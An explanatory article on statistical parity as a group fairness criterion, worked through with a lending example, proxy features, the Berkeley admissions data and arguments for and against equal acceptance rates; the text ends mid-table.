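# Statistical parity as a group fairness criterion: definition, impossibility results and measurement from labelled samples

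## What decisions, groups and outcomes does a group fairness criterion compare?

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence, is a criterion for checking whether a decision rule treats groups of people alike. A rule satisfies it when it accepts the same share of people in every protected group. Protected groups are defined by an attribute, such as race, sex or age, across which one wants to compare decisions. The criterion applies to yes-or-no decisions about many people, such as those in lending, hiring, university admission and pretrial release, whether an official or a computer program makes them.

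Statistical parity is one of many group fairness criteria, each of which requires some statistic to be equal across groups. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) traces similar criteria to the educational testing literature of the 1960s and 1970s, which computer scientists later rediscovered. It matches each of the nineteen entries in its dictionary of criteria to one of three families, all of which can be stated using four quantities.

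### Group, outcome, score and decision

Suppose a lender is deciding which loan applications to accept. Each applicant belongs to a group G, here either A or B. The outcome Y, which the lender cannot know yet, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. From features X, such as income and credit history, the lender computes a score S that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Applicants whose score is at or above a threshold get the loan (decision D = 1, acceptance), and the rest do not (D = 0).

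Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, use nearly the same set-up and code the variables so that a decision is correct when D = Y. Work on loans commonly counts default as the "positive" outcome instead. This swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives, so figures from two papers may not be directly comparable.

A group fairness criterion is a property of the joint distribution of group, outcome and decision in a population, meaning how common each combination is. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions there are eight combinations, and their shares of the population determine whether a rule satisfies any of the criteria below. Statistical parity does not use the outcome, so it needs only the share for each combination of group and decision. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016)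 calls criteria that depend only on the joint distribution "oblivious", since they ignore what the features mean and how the rule works inside. This allows them to be applied to a secret commercial score but limits what they can establish. Barocas and colleagues point out that the same difference in acceptance rates can come from a spiteful decision-maker or from a social inequality that gives one group an advantage, and the joint distribution does not in general reveal which.

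Whether a rule meets a fairness criterion also depends on the population. For a lender, the population is usually the people who applied, so a rule can pass every test on applicants even if unfair screening keeps others from applying. Nobody observes the full distribution, so an auditor estimates from a labelled sample, which records each person's group and decision and sometimes their outcome. If the true acceptance rates are 50% and 38%, a sample of 100 people from each group could easily show 46 and 43 acceptances.

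### The rates, in one example

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 in A and 300 in B would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome, here 50% for A and 30% for B. Unequal base rates are common in the data researchers use to test these ideas. In all eight comparisons that Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tabulate in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the historically advantaged group has a higher base rate than the disadvantaged group. In a set of German credit records, for instance, 73% of applicants over 25 counted as good risks, compared with 58% of those aged 25 or under.

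The lender's rule accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not, in both groups. The first figure is the true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1), and the second is the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0). (The bar means "given that".) A group's acceptance rate, the share of all its members who get the loan, is a mixture of the two, with the base rate p as the weight:

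acceptance rate = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

This gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for A and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 for B. The lender accepts 500 people from A and 380 from B.

Predictive values are the proportions of people given a particular decision whose outcomes match it. The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1), is the share of accepted applicants who repay. The negative predictive value, P(Y = 0 | D = 0), is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted. The four counts in the upper part of the table make up each group's confusion table, which cross-tabulates decisions against outcomes. Every rate in the lower part can be calculated from these counts.

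| | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted (true positives) | 400 | 240 | |
| Would repay, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 | |
| Would default, accepted (false positives) | 100 | 140 | |
| Would default, rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 560 | |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | Unequal |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | Equal: with the row above, separation holds |
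| Acceptance rate | 50% | 38% | Unequal: statistical parity fails |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 63% | Unequal: sufficiency fails |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 90% | Unequal |

Creditworthy applicants are as likely to get a loan in one group as in the other, and the same is true of applicants who would default. But members of group B get loans less often overall, and the loans they get are more likely to end in default.

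The lender's own books would not contain this whole table. Repayment shows up only for people who received a loan, a problem that goes by the name of selective labels. From its records the lender can work out the acceptance rates and the positive predictive values. The true positive rates are out of reach without further assumptions, since they depend on the 100 people in A and the 60 in B who would have repaid and never got the chance. (The outcomes that do get recorded may also be wrong, and more often wrong for one group.)

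### Three families of criteria

Statistical parity requires the decision to be independent of the group. In symbols this is D ⊥ G, where ⊥ stands for "is independent of", and for two groups it comes to

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

Separation requires the same independence among people with the same outcome, D ⊥ G | Y. For a yes-or-no decision that means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

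P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Hardt and colleagues introduced this criterion under the name equalized odds. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition for y = 1. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, while the chance for people who would default may differ between groups.

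Sufficiency swaps the decision and the outcome, requiring Y ⊥ G | D. Both predictive values must be equal across groups, so that an acceptance or a rejection is equally informative about repayment in each group. According to Mitchell and colleagues, separation is closer to the point of view of applicants, who want the same treatment as others who would behave as they would, while sufficiency is closer to that of the decision-maker, who has only the prediction to go on when deciding.

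The families can disagree on real data much as they do in the example. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, trained a logistic regression model on 1,000 German loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The true positive rate was 86% for both, so equal opportunity held. The positive predictive values were close, at 73% for men and 74% for women. But the model gave a good rating to 81% of the men and 75% of the women, which violates statistical parity, and the false positive rates of 70% and 55% violate separation. Whether the model was fair to women depends on which of these figures one thinks should be equal. Except in degenerate cases, a model that satisfies one family must violate the others whenever base rates differ.

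Each criterion also has a version for scores, with S in place of D. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) sorts the families by the distribution each one concerns: the overall distribution of the score in each group for statistical parity, the distribution of the score among people with a given outcome for separation, and the joint distribution of score and outcome for sufficiency.

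The score version of sufficiency is close to a property that many developers want anyway. A score is calibrated by group if, among the members of each group who receive the score s, a share s has a positive outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

Under calibration by group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, in both A and B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give the practical reason for wanting this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*: if a score of 0.7 meant 75% repayment in one group and 60% in the other, anyone using it would have an incentive to treat people with identical scores differently. Calibration by group implies sufficiency, and a score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by relabelling its values. Calibration describes the people with a given score collectively and guarantees nothing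 about any one person's chance of repaying.

If a score satisfies statistical parity or separation, so do decisions made by applying one threshold to everyone. Decisions based on a calibrated score, however, usually have different positive predictive values in each group. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, everyone accepted in A has a score of 0.9 and everyone accepted in B has a score of 0.6, the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability of a positive outcome in both groups.

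### Why leaving out the group does not equalise acceptance rates

One proposal, usually called fairness through unawareness, is to delete group membership from the data so that the decision rule cannot depend on it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of résumés that omit gender or ethnicity.

The lender in the example may already be doing this. Suppose it considers only whether an applicant has a clean payment record, and lends to everyone who does. In both groups, 80% of the people who would repay have a clean record, as do 20% of those who would not. The lender then accepts 500 people from A and 380 from B without knowing anyone's group. A clean record is evidence of repayment, and because repayment is more common in A, it is also weak evidence of belonging to A.

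A rule that uses only certain features can accept unequal shares of two groups only if the joint distribution of those features differs between the groups. In practice, the features often differ enough to predict group membership. Ceccon and colleagues trained models to predict a protected attribute from all the other features, and measured success by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC varied considerably across datasets. It was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a widely used set of US census records, 0.98 for ethnicity in a dataset on crime rates, 0.79 for age group in the German credit data, and 0.68 for ethnicity in a set of employment records.

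Sometimes a single value reveals a person's group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, found that the entries "Husband" and "Wife" in the Adult dataset's family relationship column reveal sex, and names ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same kind of information in lending. More often, the information is spread across many features. Barocas and colleagues show that features that are each barely related to the group can together identify it with high accuracy. If a model has been using the group attribute, deleting that column and retraining on a large set of other features can therefore produce essentially the same decisions. Decision-makers can also exploit this deliberately. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list such redundant encodings among discriminatory practices, along with redlining, the refusal of services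 to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

A model that does not take gender as an input must give the same decision to two records that differ only in gender, even if its other features reveal gender. Verma and Rubin retrained their credit model without gender, made a copy of each test applicant with the gender reversed, and found that no decision changed, whereas 8.8% had changed when gender was an input. They took this as a sign that no other feature was standing in for gender, but no decision would have changed even if one had been. Comparing the retrained model's acceptance rates for men and women, or trying to predict gender from the other features, would have been informative.

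Deleting the features that reveal group membership as well is possible, but it can take many rounds and reduces accuracy. Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute, retrained, and repeated this until their models could predict the group no better than chance. In California census data, Sharma identified educational attainment as a proxy for one racial category, and removing it lowered the AUC of a model that predicts income from 0.896 to 0.887. That loss is small, but erasing every trace of the group would require deleting many features. Calibration may also suffer. According to Barocas and colleagues, ordinary training tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated by group, but only where the model can detect group membership from its inputs.

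## What exactly does statistical parity require?

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, A and B, statistical parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups. The lender in the example accepts 50% of A and 38% of B, so it misses parity by 12 percentage points. It could meet the criterion by accepting 440 people from each group, 100 from each, or nobody. An auditor can check parity without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the criterion (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026).

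### Equivalent forms

The overall acceptance rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by group size. If the group rates are equal, each one equals the overall rate. Knowing a person's group then does not change their chance of acceptance, so the decision D is independent of the group G (D ⊥ G).

Independence can also be expressed through mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Barocas and colleagues define it using entropy H, a measure of uncertainty:

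I(D; G) = H(D) + H(G) − H(D, G).

Statistical parity holds exactly when this quantity is zero. For the lender it is about 0.011 bits, while identifying an applicant's group with certainty would take one bit. A single loan decision therefore reveals very little about the applicant's group, even though B gets 120 fewer loans than A per 1,000 applicants.

In a third form, statistical parity requires each group's share of the people who got a loan to equal its share of the population. This is equivalent to the other forms if the rule accepts at least one person, and the proof takes three lines.

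1. By Bayes' rule, P(G = g | D = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = g) × P(G = g) / P(D = 1).
2. Under statistical parity, P(D = 1 | G = g) = P(D = 1), so these terms cancel and leave P(G = g | D = 1) = P(G = g).
3. Conversely, if P(G = g | D = 1) = P(G = g) for every group, line 1 gives P(D = 1 | G = g) = P(D = 1) for every group, which is statistical parity.

Group B makes up half of the lender's applicants but receives only 380 of the 880 loans, or 43%. If B made up 60% of the town but half of the applicants, parity would still require that B receive half of the loans.

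### History and names

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted a decade of work on how to tell whether an educational or employment test was unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this work from 1966 to 1976. In 1971 Darlington listed four possible criteria, the last of which required test scores to have zero correlation with group membership. Zero correlation is in general weaker than independence, because two groups can have the same average score but a different spread. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, however, the two conditions are the same.

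Another criterion from 1971, due to Thorndike, is easy to confuse with statistical parity because later writers described it as a system of quotas. Thorndike wanted the ratio of people accepted to people who would succeed to be the same in every group, so a group's quota depends on how many of its members would succeed rather than on its size. The lender accepts 500 people from A, where 500 would repay, and 380 from B, where 300 would. The ratios are 1 and 1.27, so the lender is too generous to B by Thorndike's standard, but accepts too few people from B under statistical parity.

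Research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976, and computer scientists returned to the subject decades later. In 2010 Calders and Verwer proposed a discrimination score, the acceptance rate of the unprotected group minus that of the protected group. For the lender, if B is the protected group, the score is 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12. Their method trains a separate simple model for each group, then adjusts the models in small steps until the score is close to zero. In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (2017), Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues point out that when the decision and the group each have two values, a score of zero is equivalent to the decision being independent of the group.

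Dwork and colleagues defined "statistical parity" more generally, allowing a tolerance and more than two possible decisions. Their paper argued that the criterion is not enough for fairness. Statistical parity is also called demographic parity, independence, group fairness and disparate impact. The last two names are best avoided, because "group fairness" also covers separation and sufficiency, and "disparate impact" is a legal doctrine.

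### Several groups and several decisions

With more than two groups, statistical parity requires all of their acceptance rates to be equal. Two common measures summarise a violation in one number. The first is the largest gap between any two groups' rates, and the second is the largest distance between a group's rate and the overall rate. Suppose the lender also has 200 applicants from a group C and accepts 60 of them, or 30%. The largest gap is then 20 points, between A and C. The overall acceptance rate is 940 out of 2,200, or 42.7%, so the largest distance from it is 12.7 points, for C.

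The largest pairwise gap is at least as large as the largest distance from the overall rate, and at most twice as large. With a tolerance of 15 points, this lender would pass on distance from the overall rate but fail on the pairwise gap. The overall rate also depends on group sizes. If A had a million applicants, the overall rate would be almost exactly A's, so A would appear to be treated normally however the other groups were treated.

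Decisions can have more than two values too. A lender might offer a cheap loan, an expensive loan or nothing, and equal acceptance rates could then hide the fact that one group gets worse terms. Dwork and colleagues had a case like this in mind, in which a credit card company used data about visitors to its website to decide which cards to show them. They measure the violation by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the groups over all decisions:

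½ × Σ |P(D = d | G = A) − P(D = d | G = B)|.

Suppose 400 of the lender's 500 loans to A are cheap and 100 are expensive, while 200 of its 380 loans to B are cheap and 180 are expensive. The differences are 20 points for cheap loans, 8 for expensive loans and 12 for refusals, so the total variation distance is 20 points. No single decision or combination of decisions has a larger gap. With only two possible decisions, the total variation distance equals the parity gap.

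### Scores and thresholds

A score that is independent of the group gives parity at every common threshold. Conversely, parity at every common threshold implies that the score is independent of the group, because the shares of a group above each threshold determine its whole score distribution. Parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at the others.

Suppose that the lender's score runs from 1 to 4 and that it currently accepts people who score 3 or more.

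| Lowest score accepted | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 3 | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The largest gap in the last column, 15 points, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two score distributions:

max over t of |P(S ≥ t | G = A) − P(S ≥ t | G = B)|.

This distance is the largest parity gap that any shared threshold can produce, so it is useful to an auditor who does not know which threshold the lender will choose.

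Equal average scores do not guarantee statistical parity. If half of A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in B scores 0.5, both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts half of A and nobody in B. Kamishima and colleagues found a similar problem in some existing methods for training fair models. These methods equalise acceptance rates on the assumption that the model accepts each person at random with the probability it predicted for them, but in use the model accepts everyone above a threshold. When they modified two such methods to equalise acceptance rates in the models' actual decisions, the results came much closer to parity.

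Different thresholds for different groups can break parity. If scores have the same distribution in A and B, a threshold of 3 for A and 2 for B accepts a larger share of B, provided that anyone scores 2. But where the distributions differ, separate thresholds can create parity. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked test takers by percentile within their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming, which Congress banned in 1991. Ranking this way gives every group the same distribution of percentiles, so accepting everyone above the 60th percentile takes the top 40% of each group. This is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group on the original test scores.

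### Parity gap and parity ratio

The parity gap is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, and the parity ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. Perfect parity means a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1, but ranking violations by gap can give the opposite order from ranking them by ratio.

| Acceptance rates | Parity gap | Parity ratio | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
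| 50% and 38% (the lender) | 12 points | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 0.89 | 0.50 |

When a rule accepts 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the gap is tiny, but members of the favoured group are twice as likely to get in. With rates of 90% and 80% the gap is ten times larger, yet the ratio is much closer to one. The two measures are linked by a simple formula:

parity gap = higher acceptance rate × (1 − parity ratio).

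A limit on the gap is therefore very weak when acceptance is rare. If an employer hires 4% of the applicants from one group and none from the other, the 4-point gap is within a 5-point tolerance. The ratio of the two rates shows the problem because it is zero. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the lender's ratio is just below that threshold.

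One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections, as the last column of the table shows. When the acceptance rates are 90% and 80%, their ratio is 0.89, but members of the less favoured group are twice as likely to be rejected. The gap is 10 percentage points for both decisions. An auditor who reports a ratio for a rule that picks people for something harmful, such as detention or a fraud investigation, needs to state which decision it refers to.

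A decision can also reveal a lot about a person's group when the gap is small. With acceptance rates of 2% and 1% and groups of equal size, two-thirds of the accepted people come from one group and one-third from the other. These shares differ by 33 percentage points, although the gap is only one point. Dwork and colleagues state that if the gap is at most ε, the probabilities that an accepted person belongs to one group or the other also differ by at most ε, but this example violates that bound.

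Žliobaitė (2015) compared several such measures in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* and found that mutual information understates medium-sized violations because it does not grow in proportion to the gap. If the lender's gap doubled to 24 points, with rates of 56% and 32%, the mutual information would roughly quadruple, from 0.011 to 0.043 bits. The gap and the ratio are easier to interpret.

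### Conditional statistical parity and the Berkeley admissions

According to Žliobaitė, all of these measures may show more discrimination than there is, because they ignore possible explanations for unequal rates. Conditional statistical parity tries to take such explanations into account. It requires equal acceptance rates among people who share some legitimate characteristic L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l.

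*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces the idea to work from 2013 that tried to separate explainable from illegal discrimination in automated decisions.

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants for the autumn of 1973. The gap was far too large to be chance, but Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found in 1975 that it largely disappeared when they looked at departments separately. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments.

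| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but a much lower rate overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arose because 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. To remove the effect of these choices, Freedman and colleagues calculated what the overall rates would have been if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and got 39% for men and 43% for women.

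*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) applies conditional statistical parity to the Berkeley figures and concludes that the apparent bias disappears once one takes the department into account. The apparent bias against women does disappear, but conditional parity does not strictly hold. It requires equal admission rates for men and women in each department, and department A's rate was 20 percentage points higher for women than for men. An average over departments can hide such violations, because a department that favours men may cancel out one that favours women.

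The Berkeley figures clear the university of discrimination only if it is legitimate to condition on department. Barocas and colleagues list reasons to doubt that it is. Some departments may have been unwelcoming to women, had a reputation for treating them badly, or advertised in ways that put them off. Discrimination would then have partly shaped which departments women chose, and comparing men and women within departments would hide that effect.

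Equal rates within a department can also conceal discrimination by the department itself. Suppose a department admits 60% of strong men and 20% of weak men, but only 40% of strong women. If half of the male applicants and all of the female applicants are strong, it admits 40% of each sex. Conditional parity holds, but a strong woman has a much lower chance of admission than an equally strong man. The Berkeley data contain no measure of applicants' qualifications, so they cannot rule this out. In an exchange with Bickel, the statistician William Kruskal raised a more general version of this objection, that comparisons within departments can mislead if something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

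In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) allowed for such hidden factors and tested whether the figures for the six departments could have arisen without any direct effect of sex on admission. They found that they could, and concluded that the data leave the question of fairness "undecidable". However, their test could hardly have found anything else. It detects a direct effect only if, for some department, the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, plus the share of all female applicants who applied there and were rejected, exceeds 100% (or the same with the sexes swapped). Only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied to department C, so its total could not have exceeded 44% even if it had admitted every man and no women. The maximum is lower for the other five departments. Without information on qualifications, or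 assumptions about the hidden factors, admission figures like these cannot establish whether admissions were fair.

How much the criterion requires therefore depends on L. Mitchell and colleagues note that conditioning on the outcome turns conditional statistical parity into separation, while conditioning on every feature except the group turns it into fairness through unawareness. The lender that accepts everyone with a clean payment record and no one else satisfies conditional parity given that record, because it applies the same rule to both groups, but its parity gap is still 12 points. Any rule that ignores group membership satisfies conditional parity if L includes everything the rule uses.

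*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that decision-makers can game conditional parity, and recommends that domain experts or legal officers choose the legitimate characteristics. Reporting the unconditional gap as well is sensible because it lets readers see how much of that gap the chosen characteristics account for.

### Who within each group is accepted

Statistical parity requires a rule to accept the same share of each group, but it doesn't restrict which people the rule accepts. Suppose the lender decides to make 440 loans to each group. In A it picks 440 of the 500 applicants with a clean payment record, of whom about 352 will repay. In B it holds a lottery among all 1,000 applicants, and only about 132 of the 440 winners will repay. Parity holds exactly, even though more than half of the 300 people in B who would have repaid are refused loans. A year later, the lender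 will record a default rate of 20% in A and 70% in B.

A lender could do this on purpose, to build a case against lending to B in future. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They describe a milder version in hiring, where some firms whose interview lists are subject to audits invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. It can also happen without ill will. Barocas and colleagues point out that an employer that has mostly hired from one group has more data about that group, and may therefore choose more accurately within it.

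Parity for a group also does not imply parity for its subgroups. The lender could give all 440 of B's loans to men. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups. In one group, the advertiser picks people who are likely to be interested, and in the other, people who are very unlikely to be. Exposure to the advertisement satisfies statistical parity, but nearly all the people who click on it may come from the first group.

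## Why require equal acceptance rates, and why object?

Statistical parity does not depend on outcomes, so a rule can satisfy it while accepting the wrong people. Supporters see an advantage in ignoring outcomes, because recorded outcomes may be wrong, and more often for one group than for another.

### Biased records

Suppose the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group than of another for the same crime. Arrest records then exaggerate how often the first group reoffends. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, a 2018 paper, uses this example to argue that a model trained on such records would probably learn to discriminate. If both groups reoffend equally often, the first group would receive longer sentences without justification.

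Credit records can be misleading in a similar way. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from Reuben Binns in which lenders let men pay late but hold women to the due date. Women then have worse credit histories than men who are no better at repaying.

Suppose this has happened to group B in the running example. With the same leeway as A, 500 of its 1,000 applicants would repay, but the records count 200 of them as defaulters, leaving 300 recorded as good risks. The lender accepts 80% of the people recorded as good risks and 20% of the rest, so it accepts 240 + 40 = 280 of B's 500 creditworthy applicants, or 56%, compared with 80% in A. An auditor who trusted the records would find equal true positive rates and conclude that separation holds. The parity gap of 12 points does not depend on the records, so it would at least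 give the auditor a reason to look further.

But the gap would also be 12 points if the records were accurate, so whether the gap is evidence of unfairness depends on what one assumes about the data.

### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to base a decision from the measurements it actually has. An employer wants to know how well applicants understand the job, for example, but sees only their years of experience. Since nobody can observe the underlying qualities directly, any claim that a decision is fair rests on an assumption about them. Friedler and colleagues name two:

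- "What you see is what you get": the measurements accurately reflect the qualities.
- "We're all equal": the qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group.

Under the first assumption, differences between groups in the data are real, and equalising acceptance rates means treating similar people differently. Under the second, any large difference in the data must come from the measurements. As an example of biased measurement, Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American test takers.

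They also prove that if "we're all equal" is true, a rule that gives all groups similar decisions is non-discriminatory, meaning that the process from qualities to decisions does not distort differences between groups much more than differences within them. If the groups are within ε of each other in their qualities and within ε′ in their decisions, the ratio of between-group to within-group distortion is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ, where δ is a lower limit on the distortion within groups. The proof relies mainly on the assumption, because if the groups start out equal and receive equal decisions, the process cannot have introduced much of a difference between them.

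Biased measurement alone does not justify parity. If 400 people in B would repay but the records show 300, correcting the records would raise B's acceptance rate from 38% to 44% under the lender's rule. Raising it to A's 50% would go beyond correcting the error. Friedler and colleagues argue more generally that when the groups really differ, parity discriminates against the one that is better at the task.

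"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may differ at the time of the decision, but only because of things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The decision-maker should therefore treat them as if they were equal. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the practical consequences differ. A lender that adopts parity is correcting its mistakes under the first reading, whereas under the second it is making loans that it expects to lose money on.

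### Differences that come from injustice

Hertweck and colleagues separate the two readings by adding a first stage, people's potential at birth. They use the term "life's bias" for whatever causes groups with equal potential to develop different abilities. In a second version of Binns's example, women repay less often because they are more often single parents. Here the credit records are accurate, but the difference in repayment may still be unjust.

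The argument for parity in such cases is that people are not responsible for measurement errors or the circumstances they grew up in, so a decision should not penalise them for either. Hertweck and colleagues conclude from this that one should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias.

Whether an inequality is unjust depends on one's theory of justice. Luck egalitarians object to every inequality for which people are not responsible. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth has no influence and the institutions involved benefit the worst-off most. Some philosophers hold that parents do no injustice to other children by reading bedtime stories to their own, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others.

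*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes a duty to discount differences that past injustice has caused, and discusses who pays for it. A university may have to run summer classes for students from poorer schools, and an employer may train someone who then leaves for another firm. At the extreme, the duty could require a bank to approve a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. I expect few people would go that far, and the duty is more plausible for employers and universities, which can teach people what they missed.

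The chapter also answers the common complaint that parity ignores merit. Individuals differ in ability and ambition, but one can argue that these differences average out across large groups. A decision-maker could then choose on merit within each group and still accept the same share of each. This defence again assumes that the groups are equal in underlying ability and ambition.

Hertweck and colleagues also show that their own rule fails in both directions. In their first counterexample, discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their babies are more likely to develop a severe disorder. A prenatal therapy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. The groups have equal potential and the difference between them is unjust, so the rule requires parity. But equal treatment rates would mean withholding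 the therapy from someone who needs it or giving someone migraines for no benefit, which nobody has any reason to want.

In the second counterexample, drones rescue people after a flood. One group lives mainly in a dense city and the other mainly in the suburbs, and no injustice led them to live there. A drone sent to the city is more likely to save someone, so a system that maximises the number of lives saved might give city dwellers ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to be saved, so the system should move towards parity, but not all the way, because the number of lives saved also matters. They consider this example less robust than the first.

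The examples suggest that we have to consider what a decision does to people as well as what caused the groups to differ. The therapy is bad for people who do not need it, while everyone in a flood needs rescuing. Loans fall in between, since a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who was turned down.

### The perfect predictor

Hardt and colleagues object that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. If the lender could foresee every outcome, it would accept 500 people from A and 300 from B, and the parity gap would rise from 12 points to 20. To restore parity, the lender would have to make at least 200 decisions it knew were wrong. Separation always allows a perfect predictor and becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data.

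They add that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it matches what actually happens, but this holds only if the outcome data are accurate. If the records wrongly count 200 people in B as defaulters, a model that predicts the records perfectly will repeat those errors. The objection is stronger when the records are accurate and the difference between the groups comes from injustice. A supporter of parity then has to explain why the lender should bear the cost of that injustice, and why people who are likely to default would be better off with a loan.

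### Accepting the wrong people

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples of rules that satisfy parity but are clearly unfair. The previous section covered two of them, the self-fulfilling prophecy and the badly targeted advertisement. In the third, the most talented students in the protected group's culture go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the rest of the population it is the other way round. An organisation that looks for the most talented people by recruiting from economics at equal rates will get weaker candidates from the protected group and the strongest from the rest of the population. It makes this mistake without meaning harm, because it ignores group membership.

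A lack of data on one group can have the same effect, as the previous section noted. A related pattern in business is the "glass cliff", where struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive, and then to replace them with white men when the firm does badly.

Friedler and colleagues reply to the hiring version of the self-fulfilling prophecy, where the audit covers only interviews. An auditor who compares hiring rates instead can easily catch an employer that interviews weak minority candidates and then hires none of them. This reply works only where there is a later decision to check. A loan is the final decision, so an auditor would need data on repayment. In the earlier example of a lottery in B, repayment data would show that only 30% of the borrowers repaid, which is B's base rate, so the lender's selection was no better than chance.

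Checking parity within subgroups would catch some badly targeted rules, but only in the subgroups someone thinks to check. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser that wants to single out people with AIDS, while the law protects people with HIV. Suppose a fifth of people with HIV have AIDS. The advertiser can show its advertisement to everyone with AIDS, to nobody else with HIV, and to a fifth of the rest of the population. Parity then holds exactly for people with HIV, because a fifth of them see the advertisement, the same share as in the rest of the population.

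These examples show that parity is not *sufficient* for fairness, but not that unequal acceptance rates are acceptable. Someone who wants parity can also require careful selection.

### When treating similar people similarly gives parity

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard, that a rule should treat similar people similarly. It requires a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which runs from 0 for people who are identical for the purpose of the decision to 1 for people who are as different as possible. The rule may involve chance, and gives person x a probability M(x) of acceptance. It treats similar people similarly if, for every pair,

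|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest possible parity gap under such a rule is exactly the earthmover distance between the two groups' distributions. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth, we can measure each move as the amount of earth times the distance it travels. The earthmover distance is the smallest total needed to turn one pile into the other.

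The lender's scores from the previous section have these distributions:

| Score | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 30% | 37% |
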